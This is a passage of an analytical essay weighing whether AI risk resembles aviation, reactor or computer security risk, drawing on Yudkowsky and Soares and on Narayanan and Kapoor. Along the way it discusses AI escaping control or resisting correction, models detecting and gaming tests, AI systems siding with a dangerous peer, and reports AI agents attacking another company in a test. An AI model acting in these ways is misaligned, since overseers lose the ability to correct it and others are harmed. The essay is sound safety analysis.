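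The weakest part of their argument is the claim that most risks come from deploying AI rather than developing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, when they could not yet have been required to show a long record of reliable service. But the incident also supports the argument's emphasis on restricted access and learning from failure, since OpenAI survived it and changed its controls.

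AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces limits, and that people can rely on control without alignment. A separate critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier tools. The objection is logically fair, since a new employee's influence may also grow slowly, and an employee isn't a machine. But it leaves open whether a gradual start would give people enough time to learn.

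Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make less reassuring comparisons in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Adler's review, they describe several "curses" that have afflicted space probes, nuclear reactors and other large projects, and argue that alignment must succeed on the first try that matters. Engineers can't bring a probe back for repairs. Despite its extensive experience, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software reported thrust in one set of units and the navigation team assumed another.

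A small error in a reactor can grow quickly, because each fission releases neutrons that can cause another. If every generation had 0.1% more neutrons than the last, and all of them appeared at once, then at 10,000 generations a second the reactor's power would increase about 22,000-fold in one second. Because a small share of neutrons appear several seconds late, the actual increase is closer to 1%, and operators have time to respond. They lose that time if the reaction grows fast enough to sustain itself without the late neutrons. The engineers who built the first reactor in 1942 already knew this. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly ask what equivalent margin AI developers know about.

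Their third comparison is computer security, in which an attacker, unlike metal fatigue, looks for the one case the designer overlooked. The Future of Life Institute's podcast with Soares presents this comparison as a reason to think alignment is nearly impossible at present. *AI safety mindset* draws a similar lesson from cryptography, where anyone can invent a code that they can't break themselves. It criticizes people who propose using AI systems to check one another for rarely trying to work out how those systems could defeat the scheme.

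Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from security. They note that banks and governments use imperfect software every day, protected by several layers of defence, and that defenders can inspect their own systems and use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Both readings are accurate, since computer security has produced no unbreakable general-purpose system but has kept most losses tolerable. Which matters more depends on whether one successful attack would be tolerable and whether the defenders are roughly as capable as the attacker.

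Transformer's *Book Review* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that plans such as having AI solve the alignment problem "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem". This is a reasonable criticism of vague plans, but it isn't evidence that no good plan exists, and they don't claim that none does. Their central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, concerns superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. They have given up on the available methods, not the objective. They wouldn't call safe superintelligence impossible in the way that perpetual motion is. They think developers are about to do the equivalent of filling an untested jet with passengers, which LeCun called stupid.

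Both camps also use precedents selectively. Lawfare reports that Yudkowsky and Soares support their forecast of superintelligence by pointing out that aeroplanes and rockets once seemed unattainable, although physics permitted them. The same reasoning would make safe superintelligence attainable eventually, but it doesn't establish which would come first. A commenter on *IABIED Book Review* objects to calling the comparison with ordinary technology "the outside view", since it only picks one analogy. A comparison with space probes also picks only one. An analogy is useful once someone has said which feature the two cases share and why that feature affects the result.

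### Differences that already matter

Four of the proposed differences apply to current AI as well as to anything more advanced.

The outcomes people want are easier to measure in aviation than in AI. Plane crashes are easy to detect, and investigators can usually establish their cause, but misleading advice from an AI system may never be noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same contrast between transport, where people can often trace an injury to a faulty product, and social media, where researchers still disagree about what the product caused. The difference is much larger for AI that gives advice or influences opinions than for an agent that must not delete a database. It may also shrink over time, since carmakers did not always consider safety their responsibility and transport regulators have had over a century to develop their standards.

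Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. People wrote that switch on purpose, and investigators could hope to find it in the code or in someone's emails. A language model might learn a similar switch without anyone intending it, and nobody can simply look up the rule it follows. Operators can still measure what the model does in use, as researchers did when they measured the cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment, provided that the model doesn't detect the new measurements too.

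AI developers also have a weaker theory of why their systems behave as they do. Reactor engineers can calculate how a design will respond to an extra neutron, while AI developers mostly have to train a model and see. Technologies can still improve gradually with a weak theory. People used steam engines for more than a century before physicists explained them properly, and the engineers of the Comet airliner misunderstood how its cabin would age. A weak theory is a much bigger problem for anyone who has to guarantee, before the first use, how a system will behave in situations unlike those in the tests. Optimists who expect iteration to work can therefore accept a weak theory more easily than optimists who expect a proof.

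The last of these differences is that AI becomes more capable while researchers look for methods. Aircraft also became larger and faster while engineers were learning to make them safe, and the Comet shows how a tested method can stop working when a design reaches new conditions. But the Comet's operators could ground it for years and go back to propeller aircraft. An AI company whose rivals keep releasing better models may not think it can withdraw its own and go back to older ones. How much this difference matters depends on how long a safeguard takes to develop compared with the time before a new model makes it inadequate. For example, if a monitor takes two years to build and works on only one year's models, the developers will always be without one for their newest system, but if it works for five years, they have time to build its replacement.

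### Differences that depend on extreme capability

When a chatbot gives bad advice or an agent deletes some files, people can usually repair the damage and change the system. The claim that there is no second chance applies only to AI capable enough to prevent people from correcting it, or to cause so much harm that nobody is able to try again. For such AI, this is the strongest difference from technologies like aviation, which became safer largely because people investigated crashes.

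The comparison with other technologies can fail even if most AI failures are recoverable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each serious failure has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. If developers need 50 serious failures to learn how to make the system safe, the chance that at least one is unrecoverable is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If they need only 25, the chance is still about 22%. Aviation didn't face this risk, because no single crash could end the industry or anything larger.

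Developers could try to learn from smaller failures first, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. This works if the small failures have the same causes as the large ones. The Comet in the water tank burst the same way as the Comets in the air, so investigators could learn from it without anybody on board. Similarly, a weak AI system that misunderstands its instructions may reveal a problem that a stronger one will have. But a weak system that can't escape control gives little evidence of what a stronger one would do once it could escape. Developers who test a strong system in a restricted environment have a similar problem, because they want to know what it would do with an opportunity that the restriction removes.

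How much this matters depends on whether capability jumps suddenly. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for saying little about how superintelligence would arise, even though their case relies on a single system that other systems can't monitor or counter. If capability instead grows in small steps and many systems are about equally strong, people can learn more from each step. But opponents of Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that developers will stop to examine the results of each step, and that other AI systems that could counter a dangerous one won't share its faults or take its side.

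Human precedents for oversight also fail mainly at this extreme. Independent experts can still check much of what current AI produces. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will remain true because people will use AI as well, and they doubt that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in parts of reactor control, they expect engineers to automate that narrow part and leave people in charge of the whole. Aguirre's example is harder for them to answer because it concerns a worker who is a thousand times faster at everything. People could still limit what he was allowed to do, but they would have to set the limits before he started, and if they took a morning to notice a mistake, he would have had the equivalent of several months to act on it.
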